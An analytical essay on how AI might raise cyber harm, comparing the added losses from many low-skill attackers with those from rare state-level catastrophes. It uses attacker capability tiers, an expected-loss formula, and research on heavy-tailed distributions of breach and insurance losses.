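# Does AI add more cyber harm through many low-skill attackers or a few elite ones?

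## What does it mean to add up harm across different attackers?

Cyberattacks are attempts to break into computers, disable them, or use them to steal from people. Attackers range from amateurs using rented software to the intelligence services of large states. AI systems that write code, find software flaws and compose convincing messages can help any of them, and researchers disagree about where that help will do the most damage. Some expect most of the added harm to come from many low-skill attackers doing more of what they already do. Others worry mainly that a few very destructive operations will become more likely. To settle the disagreement, researchers need a way to measure the harm from very different attacks on the same scale.

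LabHost is a good example of the low-skill end. It was a website that rented out ready-made phishing pages, which imitated the sites of banks, health agencies and postal services and collected the passwords and card details that visitors entered. By the start of 2024 it had 2,000 paying users and more than 40,000 fraudulent sites, according to Finextra's *Police bust cybercrime phishing subscription network*, and customers who wanted to target victims in any country paid £200 to £300 a month. They did not need to know much about computers, and EM360Tech describes a tutorial made for the less technical ones. After police shut the service down, the Metropolitan Police's *Law enforcement infiltrates fraud platform used by thousands of criminals worldwide* reported just under 70,000 UK victims and a worldwide total of 480,000 stolen card numbers, 64,000 PINs and more than a million passwords.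 LabHost earned only about €1 million, but its customers' victims lost far more, according to *Phishers caught on the hook* by Estonia's Information System Authority.

NotPetya, which Russia released against Ukraine in June 2017, was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone directing it. It destroyed data on the machines it reached. Its makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it severely harmed companies around the world. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the cost at about $10 billion.

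The severity of an attack is the damage one incident does, usually measured in dollars. NotPetya was a single attack of enormous severity. Stealing one card number does very little damage, but LabHost's customers did it hundreds of thousands of times.

### From amateurs to states

Researchers who study AI and cyber risk often grade attacks on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. The scale has five operational capacity tiers, OC1 to OC5, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses them unchanged. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), add a rough count of how many actors in the world can reach each tier but no higher. The counts come from a survey of about twenty cybersecurity experts and forecasters, so they are accurate to an order of magnitude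 at best.

| Tier | An operation comparable to | Example | Actors with this ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Well-known criminal hacker groups | 100 to 1,000 |
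| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | North Korea, Iran | 10 to 50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

LabHost's customers belong near the bottom of the range. Organised ransomware groups, which encrypt a company's files and demand payment for the key, are in the middle. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) place them at OC3 in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. "Low-skill" and "elite" are the ends of this range, and some of the best-known cybercrime falls between them.

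The tiers grade operations, and an actor can always work below its highest tier. RAND counts even experienced hackers as OC1 when they attack at random. This distinction matters when classifying NotPetya. Russia has OC5 capacity, but the worm relied on exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) that the US National Security Agency had written and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked two months before the attack. An actor some way below OC5 could perhaps have done the rest.

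The bottom tier has about 200,000 times as many actors as the top tier, but the top tier's budget ceiling is a million times higher. Budgets don't measure damage, but these figures suffice to show that neither tier can be dismissed based on its number of actors or budget alone. Known incidents also undercount attacks by the top tier. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

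### The sum

Murray, of the research group SaferAI, and colleagues break the harm from each kind of attack into four factors. Multiplied together, the factors give the expected annual loss from that kind of attack, and adding up the kinds gives the total:

**Expected annual loss = Σ (attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success)**

The sign Σ means "add up over all kinds of attack". An example with invented numbers shows how amateurs and states can cause the same average harm. Suppose that 100,000 amateurs each send 1,000 phishing messages a year, that one message in a hundred works, and that each success costs the victim $1,000. That makes 100 million attempts, a million successes and a loss of $1 billion a year. Now suppose that five states each attempt two very destructive operations a year, that each attempt has a 1% chance of working, and that each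 success does $10 billion of damage. Those ten attempts produce an average of 0.1 successes a year, or one a decade, so the average loss is also $1 billion a year.

The phishing and the state operations both cost about $1 billion a year on average. The phishing costs about that much every year, while the state operations cost nothing in roughly nine years out of ten and $10 billion in the other. An analyst who gathered data for five years would have a 60% chance of seeing no loss from the state operations, and might conclude that they were harmless. Real losses are also heavy-tailed (very large incidents are rare but make up much of the total), which makes the average even harder to estimate.

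The analyst should do the multiplication separately for each kind of attack. Doubling the number of amateurs would add $1 billion to the $2 billion total, because more amateurs sending phishing messages would not change the number of state operations. If the analyst pooled the amateurs with the states, the average damage per success would be about $2,000, and doubling the number of amateurs would appear to add $2 billion.

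Real campaigns rarely provide clear figures for all four factors. Heise online's *Phishing network around "Darcula" exposed for scam text messages* reports that investigators observed the Darcula text-message phishing network for seven months and counted 13 million clicks on its links and 884,000 people who entered their card details, or about one for every fifteen clicks. The chance per message sent must have been lower, since plenty of people ignore such messages, so whoever fills in the formula has to count attempts and successes in the same unit. The number of attackers is also unclear. Heise online gives 600 people, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Darcula Phishing as a Service Operation Snares 800,000+ Victims* gives 600 groups. This discrepancy doesn't change the product, because more attackers behind the same 13 million clicks means fewer attempts for each of them.

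### Where AI enters

AI can change any of the four factors, including the number of attackers. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (2026) that computers have long let people do things that once required skill. "Script kiddies" could attack systems they did not understand because someone else had written the tools, and each improvement in the tools enlarged the pool of possible attackers. AI systems that can carry out an attack with little direction greatly accelerate this trend.

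Attempts per attacker depend on labour. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that the number of attacks today is limited by a shortage of trained people, not of targets. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many businesses without such a policy have escaped attack because they were not worth a skilled person's time. If software does the work, each additional attack takes less human labour, and more of these businesses become worth attacking. Darcula's operators have already added generative AI to their service to write customised scam messages.

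Small improvements at each step of an attack can more than double its chance of success. Murray and colleagues model an attack as a chain of steps, such as getting in, gaining further privileges and encrypting files, and assume that every step has to work. An attack with five steps and a 50% chance at each succeeds about 3% of the time. With a 60% chance at each step, it succeeds almost 8% of the time.

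Damage per successful attack goes up if AI lets attackers take on larger and richer victims. Murray and colleagues call this "target uplift" and say they have no simple equation for it.

"Uplift" is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would achieve without it. Murray and colleagues express its parts as ratios. Volume uplift is the total number of attempts (attackers times attempts per attacker) with AI divided by the total without it. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. If AI doubled the number of attackers and each made 1.5 times as many attempts, volume uplift would be 3. The five-step attack above has an efficacy uplift of about 2.5, so if damage per success stayed the same, expected annual loss would be about 7.5 times as high.

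### What counts as a loss

The fourth factor hides a good deal of bookkeeping. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, sort costs into four classes:

- Direct losses are the money that passes from victims to criminals, ransoms included.
- Response costs are what victims spend on investigating and repairing the damage, on legal fees and on replacing equipment.
- Defence spending is the cost of prevention.
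- Indirect costs include interrupted business, stolen intellectual property, lost trust in online services, and death or injury when an attack disrupts health care.

Defence spending has to be added to the four-factor formula as a separate item, because firms pay for it whether or not anyone attacks. Indirect costs are a bigger problem. Lukosiute and colleagues leave them out of their global estimate as too hard to measure, so their total excludes the revenue firms lose while their systems are down. Halstead and Righetti include lost revenue when they estimate the cost of worms. Comparing a worm's cost with the global total therefore understates the relative harm of ordinary crime. The global total also includes some damage from state espionage, and about $100 billion of defence spending that protects against states as well as criminals, which biases the comparison in the other direction.

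Some harms have no dollar value in any of these estimates, and both low-skill and elite attackers cause them. Tycoon 2FA, another rented phishing service, gave criminals access to nearly 100,000 organisations and hit health care and education hardest, according to Shadowserver's *Tycoon 2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Disruption*. At the elite end, China's 2015 theft of security clearance files on millions of Americans matters mostly for its effect on relations between states. Murray and colleagues acknowledge psychological and physical harm, including loss of life, but for simplicity they count only economic harm in dollars. This is a reasonable choice for a first model, but it understates the harm from espionage.

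### Two positions

Those who expect many small attacks to add the most harm start from the total cost of everyday cybercrime, which consists of thefts, frauds, extortions and break-ins that are each small next to the yearly total. Lukosiute and colleagues put the cost of all cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. As an illustration, a 20% rise would add $100 billion a year, and a 2% rise would add $10 billion, about as much as NotPetya cost. Such a rise would not require new kinds of attack, only more efficient use of existing methods. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, commented that attacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, the study's level for a catastrophe, but this was not a finding of the study. Lukosiute and colleagues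 leave the size of AI's real effect to later research, and they allow that better defences could make the net effect beneficial.

Those who expect rare operations to dominate argue that a single cyber catastrophe, an event that harms many organisations at once, could cost more than years of ordinary crime. They therefore see past losses as a poor guide to how bad an attack could be. WannaCry, a worm released a month before NotPetya, contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, and Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions of the two worms could have cost around $100 billion. In their account, one narrow skill holds such attacks back: writing an "elite exploit", code that takes control of widely used software remotely, with high privileges and with no action by the user. Between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, individual hackers regularly released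 worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. AI that could write elite exploits might let individuals do this again, so the argument is partly about the number of attackers too. Other catastrophes would need much more than one skill. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a report by Matthew van der Merwe on the US power grid, in which a catastrophic attack means a blackout for around 100 million people lasting roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid to date, so attackers are still far from having carried out an attack on that scale.

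If ordinary cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a $100 billion worm would do as much damage as about ten weeks of it. At the bottom of the estimated range, $100 billion a year, the worm would match a full year. But the dispute is about how much harm AI adds, and the added harm from each could be equal. Suppose AI raised the $500 billion annual cost of ordinary cybercrime by 2% and the yearly chance of a $100 billion worm by ten percentage points. Each change would add $10 billion to the expected annual loss.

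## How unequal are losses from cyber incidents?

No known worm has caused $100 billion in losses, so any estimate of the chance of one has to be based on smaller incidents. The estimate depends on how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger.

Human heights vary far less than losses from cyber incidents. The tallest man on record stood 2.72 metres, about 1.6 times the average man's height. Adding him to a group of a thousand people would raise their average height by about a millimetre. Measuring a few hundred adults therefore gives a good estimate of the average, and measuring one more would barely change it.

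Cyber losses are far more unequal. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) lists 719 malicious data breaches with known costs. The median cost was $530,000, but a few enormous breaches pulled the average up to about $25 million, 47 times the median. Counts of stolen records are just as lopsided. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016) reports that breaches of more than 50,000 records made up less than a tenth of incidents but about 99% of the records.

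### Power laws and lognormals

The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the power law. Above some minimum size u, the chance that a loss exceeds x is:

**P(loss > x) = (u / x)^b**

The number b is the tail exponent. If b is 2, losses above ten times a given size are a hundred times rarer than losses above that size. If b is 1, they are ten times rarer, and if b is 0.7, only five times rarer. A smaller b means extreme losses are more common. Some papers instead report the exponent of the density, which describes the chance of a loss close to a given size. That exponent is b plus 1.

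The average loss is finite only if b is above 1. Suppose an analyst sorts losses into bands, from $1,000 to $10,000, from $10,000 to $100,000 and so on. Each band's contribution to the average is the size of its losses times the chance that a loss falls in it. With b at 0.7, losses in each band are ten times larger than in the band below and about a fifth as common, so each band contributes twice as much as the one below. Because the bands never end, the average is infinite. With b at 1.24, losses in each band are about 17 times rarer than in the band below, so each band contributes only 58% as much and the average is finite. With b at exactly 1, every band contributes the same amount, so the average is again infinite.

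Any actual list of losses has a finite average, but with b at or below 1 that average never settles as the list grows, because eventually an incident outweighs much of what came before. Although the world contains a finite amount of money, Chen and Wang (2024) argue in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and that imposing a maximum loss can give unstable or misleading answers.

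In a hypothetical case, the minimum loss is $1,000 and b is 0.7. If no loss can exceed $1 billion, the average loss is about $145,000. Raising the limit to $100 billion quadruples the average to about $584,000, although almost nobody would ever suffer a loss above $1 billion. The median is about $2,700 in both cases.

The main alternative to the power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. Quantities that grow by percentages, such as company sizes, tend to follow this distribution. A lognormal can be extremely unequal, but its average is always finite. Each further tenfold increase in loss size cuts the probability by a larger factor than the one before, whereas under a power law the factor stays the same.

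### Stolen records

Much of the early evidence concerns stolen records, because organisations disclose those more often than they disclose costs. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) covers 956 incidents from 2000 to 2008, mostly in the United States, in which organisations lost personal data. Above about 70,000 records, the sizes followed a power law with an exponent b of 0.7 ± 0.1. The number of incidents rose steeply until the middle of 2006, but the distribution of sizes stayed the same. Maillart and Sornette also found no significant difference between businesses, schools and universities, government agencies and medical institutions.

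Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, reached a different answer when they analysed 2,253 American breaches between 2005 and 2015. They fitted more than 20 distributions to breaches of all sizes, including small ones, and statistical tests rejected all but the lognormal.

The two results are closer than they look. In the lognormal that Edwards and colleagues fitted to malicious breaches, breaches of more than ten million records are about 6 times rarer than those of more than one million. Breaches of more than 100 million are about 9 times rarer again, and those of more than a billion about 14 times rarer still. A power law with b at 0.7 would give a factor of 5 at every step. The curves nearly agree at the first step, where there are data, and diverge at the later ones, where there are hardly any. Edwards and colleagues call the earlier power law indistinguishable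 from the tail of their lognormal. They also acknowledge that the largest breaches, which are the ones at issue here, stray from their fitted curve.

*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) compared candidate distributions for the size of breaches in American hacking incidents since 2014. A plain power law gave an exponent b of about 0.35, which means that breaches above ten times a given size were a little less than half as common as breaches above that size. But the plain power law fitted significantly worse than either a lognormal or a power law with a maximum size, and there was too little evidence to choose between those two.

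If a maximum exists, it is hard to estimate. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette tried in a 2016 study of 619 large breaches from eight years. Their tests strongly favoured a maximum, which they put at about 200 million records, close to the largest breaches in their data. They expected it to grow by half over the next five years. The 2019 dataset contains a breach of three billion records, 15 times their original estimate. I would not expect a similar estimate for dollar losses to be much more accurate.

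### From records to dollars

The cost of a data breach rises more slowly than the number of records breached. Wheatley and colleagues cite two estimates. In one, based on breaches of up to 100,000 records, cost rises with the number of records to the power of 0.76, so a breach ten times larger costs about six times as much. In the other, which includes larger breaches, the power is 0.3, so a breach ten times larger costs only about twice as much.

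This difference determines whether the average loss is finite. If cost follows such a rule, the tail exponent for dollars is the exponent for records divided by the rule's power. Maillart and Sornette's 0.7 becomes 0.92 under the first rule, so the average is still infinite, and 2.3 under the second, well above the threshold of 1 for a finite average. The choice of rule can also change which breaches account for most of the cost. Wheatley and colleagues roughly estimate that American breaches of up to 100,000 records cost a little over $40 billion a year and larger ones about $10 billion, even though the larger ones include nearly all the stolen records.

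Malavasi and colleagues avoided the conversion by using dollar losses from Advisen, a commercial database. They estimated b from the largest losses in each category and typically got values below 0.5. They concluded that the distribution of cyber losses generally has an infinite mean, whatever the kind of incident or the industry. Chen and Wang cite two other studies that put b for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7, about the same as for nuclear power accidents.

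The Advisen result calls for caution. The database held 132,126 incidents from 2008 to 2020, but only 3,792 had usable information on the loss and the company, and many of those were not attacks. The largest category, with 1,417 incidents, is the unauthorised use of personal information to contact people or publicise things about them, which a company can do without being hacked. The category with the highest average loss, $86 million, is IT processing errors. The statistical method also matters, as *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) found that robust estimators, which limit the influence of a few unusual records, had a critical effect on the tail estimated from Advisen data.

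Police data from France suggest the opposite. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, studied 208,037 complaints to the Gendarmerie between 2015 and 2019, of which 60,985 stated a loss. Most came from individuals, and most concerned fraud. Above about €10,000, b was 1.24, so the average is finite but the variance (the usual measure of spread) is infinite. They checked the 1,100 largest entries by hand and found that the most common error was a missing decimal point, which turned €500.00 into €50,000. A few such errors can distort the result when data are heavy-tailed.

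The French and American figures may both be right, because a defrauded individual can lose only what he owns or can borrow, while a large company can lose billions. If so, analysts can estimate the average damage from a successful everyday fraud if they have enough complaints, but the average for successful attacks on large organisations depends heavily on the worst few cases.

Attacks are also more prominent among the costliest incidents than among ordinary ones. *The drivers of cyber risk* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 incidents and found that malicious incidents cost less than accidental ones on average, but the costliest malicious incidents cost more than the costliest accidental ones. Incidents that hit several firms at once also cost more.

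### Cyber kittens

Those shared incidents are the ones that could become catastrophes, but too few catastrophes have happened to fit a distribution to them. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) instead studied "cyber kittens", events with at least two victims and a total cost below $1 billion. They assume that kittens and catastrophes follow the same distribution, so the many small events can be used to learn about the few large ones.

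The analysis used insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024. Google's Gemini, a language model, classified each claim as a one-off or part of a wider event, based on the claim's description. This identified more than 150 events behind over 5,000 claims, and a manual check of 300 claims tied to events found four mistakes. Four of the events were catastrophes. The largest by number of victims was MOVEit, in which criminals exploited a flaw in file-transfer software. Another was the CrowdStrike outage, which was caused by a faulty software update, not an attacker.

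Henderson and colleagues measured an event's size by the number of organisations that claimed, adjusted for the number of claims available in each year. They did not use dollars because insurers cover only part of each loss and many claims were still open. The count is a reasonable but loose substitute for dollar losses. All four catastrophes were among the ten largest events by this count, but one of them, the attack on the car-dealer software maker CDK Global, ranked seventh, behind three events classed as kittens.

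The best-fitting power law had a density exponent of 1.74, so b is 0.74, and an event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. In a test of the fit, 52% of artificial datasets generated from the fitted curve matched it less well than the real data did, and anything above 10% counts as plausible.

They then extended the curve to events far larger than any in the data. The table converts event sizes to dollars using their deliberately high figure of $2 billion for MOVEit. The last column is the loss divided by the return period, the average wait for an event at least that large.

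| Size relative to MOVEit | Loss | Return period (years) | Standard deviation (years) | Loss per year of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | 4.2 | 2.9 | $0.5 billion |
| 10 | $20 billion | 27.8 | 40.2 | $0.7 billion |
| 100 | $200 billion | 205.9 | 621.0 | $1.0 billion |
| 250 | $500 billion | 474.1 | 1,904.4 | $1.1 billion |
| 1,000 | $2 trillion | 906.1 | 4,486.4 | $2.2 billion |

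The last column keeps rising, as it should when b is below 1. If the curve continues, events larger than any in history contribute most to the average. But the bottom row depends entirely on that assumption, and we can't tell from five years of claims whether a $2 trillion cyber event is even possible.

The 206-year figure for an event 100 times the size of MOVEit is also very imprecise. Henderson and colleagues refitted the curve to 10,000 resampled versions of their data, and the standard deviation of the resulting waits was three times the average. Some versions gave thin tails and waits of thousands of years, which raise the average. Scaling the 4.2-year figure with the original b of 0.74 gives about 130 years.

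Resampling accounts only for chance in which events occurred, not for the possibility that the power law is the wrong curve. A lognormal and a power law with a gradual cutoff both fitted slightly, but not significantly, better, and either would make the largest events rarer. Henderson and colleagues kept the plain power law because they wanted a worst-case bound. They also suggest that the true tail might be thinner because potential victims react. For example, as word of NotPetya spread, companies it had not yet reached switched off their computers.

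Some historical evidence points the other way. The fit predicts one event ten times MOVEit's size in about 28 years, but a list of past catastrophes includes nine since 1998, if MOVEit cost $1 billion. Henderson and colleagues consider their result plausible because most of the nine came early in the period and the number of victims is only loosely linked to dollar losses. Still, one check suggests the estimate is too high and another suggests it is too low, so it should not carry much weight in either direction. Quoting "once in 206 years" as a measured rate would be a mistake.

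### Missing incidents and short records

Small losses are missing from all of these datasets. Dacorogna and colleagues cite an estimate that the true number of ransomware incidents in France was roughly 250 times the number of complaints. Maillart and Sornette think their power law breaks down below 70,000 records because small thefts from home computers never reached the database. Fitting only the large incidents protects the estimate of b, but the estimated number of incidents will still be too low, and the average loss per incident will be too high if the missing ones are mostly small. Such data therefore make cybercrime losses look more concentrated in large incidents than they are.

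A few years of data can also show a large increase that is due to chance. Edwards and colleagues simulated breaches from a model with no trend, and in 17.6% of cases the number of stolen records rose by as much as 282% from one year to the next. Anyone who compares the years before and after a new AI system could easily mistake such a jump for an effect of AI.

Losses are unequal whether they are measured in records, victims or money, whether the data come from police, insurers or public disclosures, and whether researchers fit a power law or a lognormal. Within the range researchers have observed, a tenfold increase in the size of large breaches and shared events has usually come with a drop in frequency of well under tenfold. The claim that average dollar losses are infinite is much weaker, because it depends on the dataset, the estimator and the rule for converting records into costs.

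The assumed maximum loss can therefore affect the expected annual loss from catastrophes as much as the data do. Two analysts who cap losses at $100 billion and $1 trillion can fit the same incidents equally well and still disagree about whether rare attacks account for more expected loss than common ones. Both should state their maximum and show how much changing it affects the result.

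## What happens to the total and to the worst year when attacks multiply?

AI could make everyday attacks, catastrophic ones, or both more common. Either change raises the average yearly loss, but the one that raises it more may barely affect the chance of a disastrous year, as an example with invented numbers shows.

### A worked example

Suppose that a million everyday incidents happen each year and cost $100,000 each on average. Suppose also that a catastrophe, meaning an event that costs more than $1 billion, happens once every five years on average. Assume that catastrophe losses follow a power law with b at 0.74, the exponent that Henderson and colleagues fitted to insurance claims, and that no catastrophe can cost more than $1 trillion. The exponent is the only input that comes from data.

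**Expected annual loss = (everyday incidents × their average cost) + (catastrophes × their average cost)**

This sum is correct even if the incidents are related to one another, because averages always add up. Everyday incidents contribute $100 billion. The average cost of a catastrophe depends on the minimum loss u, the exponent b and the ratio r of the maximum loss to the minimum:

**Average loss = u × b / (1 − b) × (r^(1 − b) − 1) / (1 − r^(−b))**

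If u is $1 billion and r is 1,000, the average catastrophe costs $14.4 billion. At a rate of 0.2 a year, catastrophes add $2.9 billion to the annual total, bringing it to about $103 billion.

About 2.7% of catastrophes cost more than $100 billion. Multiplying that share by the yearly catastrophe rate of 0.2 gives a yearly chance of about 0.5%, or one such event about every 180 years. The table shows what happens if everyday incidents rise by 20% or catastrophes become three times as common.

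| | Everyday incidents | Catastrophes | Expected annual loss | Yearly chance of a $100 billion event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 billion | $2.9 billion | $102.9 billion | 0.5% |
| 20% more everyday incidents | $120 billion | $2.9 billion | $122.9 billion | 0.5% |
| Three times as many catastrophes | $100 billion | $8.6 billion | $108.6 billion | 1.6% |

The 20% rise in everyday incidents adds $20 billion to the average year, while tripling the catastrophes adds less than $6 billion. Catastrophes would have to become about eight times as common to add $20 billion. But only the extra catastrophes make a $100 billion event more likely.

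The extra everyday incidents slightly raise the chance that a year's total passes $200 billion, from about 0.5% to about 0.7%. Once they cost $120 billion, a catastrophe of $80 billion is enough to push the total past that level.

### Why one event makes the worst year

If everyday incidents are independent and none is enormous, bad luck alone will not produce a disastrous year. Even if the cost per incident had a standard deviation of $1 million, ten times the average, the yearly total would have a standard deviation of only about $1 billion, so it would stay within a few billion dollars of $100 billion almost every year.

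Heavy-tailed losses behave differently. In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman imagines 50 students whose heights total about 300 feet and whose Instagram followers total 1,025,000. Many of the students must be fairly tall, because one unusually tall person could raise the total by only a few feet. But most of the followers probably belong to one celebrity with about a million.

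Catastrophe losses resemble the followers. Suppose two catastrophes happen in one year. Each has a 5% chance of costing more than $50 billion, so the chance that both do is about 0.25%. The chance that at least one costs more than $100 billion is 5.4%, about twenty times higher. A loss above $50 billion is less than twice as likely as one above $100 billion, which does not make up for needing two of them. Other combinations, such as $80 billion and $30 billion, can also pass $100 billion, but they are uncommon too. When two catastrophes together cost more than $100 billion, one of them has passed that mark alone about 94% of the time. Across all years with total losses above $100 billion, the figure is about 99%, because two catastrophes rarely fall in the same year.

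Mathematicians call this the principle of the single big jump. For large values of z, *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) gives it as:

**P(year's total > z) ≈ expected number of events × P(one event > z)**

The single-big-jump rule holds for lognormal losses as well as power-law ones, so an analyst can use it without knowing which distribution is right. How extreme a year must be before the rule is accurate depends on how unequal the losses are. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* tests the rule on a lognormal in which about one loss in 44 is more than 55 times the median, with an average of 100 losses a year. The rule approaches the exact answer for extreme years, while a bell curve with the correct mean and variance does badly. For the worst year in a thousand, the bell curve gives a total of about 2,400 times the median loss, and the rule gives about 5,100 times.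 But the rule is very inaccurate on a milder lognormal, in which one loss in 44 is more than seven times the median.

Actual losses show the same concentration. In the Advisen figures in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, the largest of 668 losses in the information sector was $5 billion, or 62% of the sector's total. The largest of 146 losses in education was $26 million, only 17% of that sector's total.

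Under the same rule, if losses had no maximum, a one-in-200-year loss would grow in proportion to the number of events raised to the power 1/b. With b at 0.74, tripling the number of catastrophes would multiply that loss by 3^(1/0.74), or 4.4. The $1 trillion maximum weakens this effect, but tripling still raises the one-in-200-year loss from about $110 billion to about $310 billion.

### Changing the maximum loss

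The $1 trillion maximum is the hardest input to justify. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) explain why data rarely help in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*. If the true maximum is far above any recorded value, distributions with and without a maximum look almost identical over the observed range. They differ only near the maximum, where there are no observations.

| Maximum loss | Average catastrophe | Catastrophe losses per year | Yearly chance of an event above $100 billion |
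|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $6.8 billion | $1.4 billion | None |
| $1 trillion | $14.4 billion | $2.9 billion | 0.5% |
| $10 trillion | $28.4 billion | $5.7 billion | 0.6% |

Raising the maximum loss from $1 trillion to $10 trillion nearly doubles the average loss from a catastrophe but barely changes the chance of a $100 billion event. The increase in the average comes from events above $1 trillion, which almost never happen.

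The results also depend on how an analyst imposes the maximum. The example removes all losses above $1 trillion and spreads their probability over the smaller ones. Counting each of those larger losses as exactly $1 trillion instead would raise the average catastrophe to $20.3 billion and the chance of a $100 billion event to 0.7%. Taleb and Cirillo prefer a smooth transformation that avoids an abrupt cutoff at the maximum.

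None of these choices changes which kind of attack contributes more to the average. With a $10 trillion maximum, tripling the catastrophes adds about $11 billion, less than the $20 billion from a 20% rise in everyday incidents. The maximum would have to be about $440 quadrillion, several thousand times the yearly output of the world economy, for catastrophes to cost $100 billion a year at their original frequency. Lowering b also has a limited effect. With b at 0.6 and the original maximum, catastrophes cost $4.5 billion a year and the chance of a $100 billion event is about 1%.

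The frequency of catastrophes and the cost of everyday crime matter more. If everyday incidents cost $10 billion a year instead of $100 billion, a 20% rise would add only $2 billion. Tripling the number of catastrophes would then add more to both the average year and the worst year.

### If everyday attacks can become catastrophes

So far, we have assumed that no everyday incident can grow into a catastrophe. Suppose instead that everyday losses follow the same power law, with b at 0.74 and a maximum of $1 trillion. A minimum loss of about $85 keeps the average at $100,000, so a million incidents still cost $100 billion a year on average.

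The total is now below roughly $50 billion in half of all years, but a few terrible years make the average twice as high. The chance of a $100 billion incident in a given year is about 15%, and 20% more attacks would raise it to about 17%, even if no attacker became more skilled.

Doubling the number of attacks multiplies the typical total by about 2.5. The largest losses dominate the total, so it grows at the same rate as they do. The largest of n losses is usually near the size that only one loss in n exceeds, which under the power law is u × n^(1/b), or about $11 billion for a million incidents. Doubling n multiplies that size by 2^(1/b), which is about 2.5 when b is 0.74.

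The average total, by contrast, only doubles, because the average loss is finite. The typical total also grows more slowly once the largest losses reach the maximum, which happens at about 28 million incidents a year in this version of the example.

Maillart and Sornette apply the growth rule to time. With b at 0.7 and thefts not yet near any maximum size, they expect the cumulative number of stolen records to grow as time to the power 1.4. After ten years, the total would be about 25 times the first year's figure, rather than ten times, even if the number of thefts per year stayed the same. A longer period has more chances to include an enormous theft, so a rising average loss is weak evidence that attackers have improved.

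Insurers usually rely on having many customers to make total losses predictable, but this can fail too. Pal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age*, compare the average of 100 independent losses with a single loss. The average's spread is a tenth as wide if losses follow a bell curve, the same if they follow a Cauchy distribution (b is 1), and 100 times as wide if they follow a Lévy distribution (b is 0.5). Pal and colleagues also warn about pooling catastrophic losses that have a maximum.

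Chen and Wang describe an even stronger result for independent power-law losses with b at or below 1. Spreading the risk makes an insurer worse off, because an insurer who covers a tenth of each of ten such losses is more likely to exceed any given high payout than one who covers all of a single loss.

Most everyday crime probably doesn't have such a heavy tail. A 15% yearly chance would mean a $100 billion incident every six years or so, and no known worm has cost that much. If b were 1.24, as in the French police complaints, and the average stayed at $100,000, the chance would fall to about 0.5%, and doubling the number of attacks would roughly double the typical total. Even 0.5% is probably too high for ordinary fraud, because a fraudster can't steal more than the victim owns.

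But limiting each victim's loss does not limit the total loss from one event. Taleb and Cirillo make this point about reinsurers, which insure other insurers. Each contract has a maximum payout, but a reinsurer can hold many contracts exposed to the same source of risk.

### When many attacks share a cause

In early 2021, attackers exploited four previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, a widely used email system. Zeller and Scherer (2024), in *Is accumulation risk in cyber methodically underestimated?*, cite an estimate of 60,000 victims worldwide. At $100,000 per incident, as in the worked example, the losses would total $6 billion, which would be catastrophic even though no single victim's loss would be.

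Zeller and Scherer show how much such events matter by imagining an insurer with ten clients. In an average year, one event hits a single client, one hits two clients, and so on up to one that hits all ten. The clients therefore suffer 55 incidents in an average year and 113 in the worst year out of 200. If the incidents were independent, the average would still be 55, but the worst year out of 200 would have 76.

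The same thing can happen in the worked example. Suppose there are 800,000 unrelated everyday incidents a year, and in one year out of ten attackers also use a single flaw against two million victims. If the cost per incident stays the same, the average is still a million incidents and $100 billion a year. But everyday losses are $80 billion in nine years out of ten and $280 billion in the other, so the yearly chance of a $100 billion event rises from 0.5% to about 10%. Two million victims is over thirty times the Exchange estimate, so this is an extreme case, but smaller shared events would have the same kind of effect.

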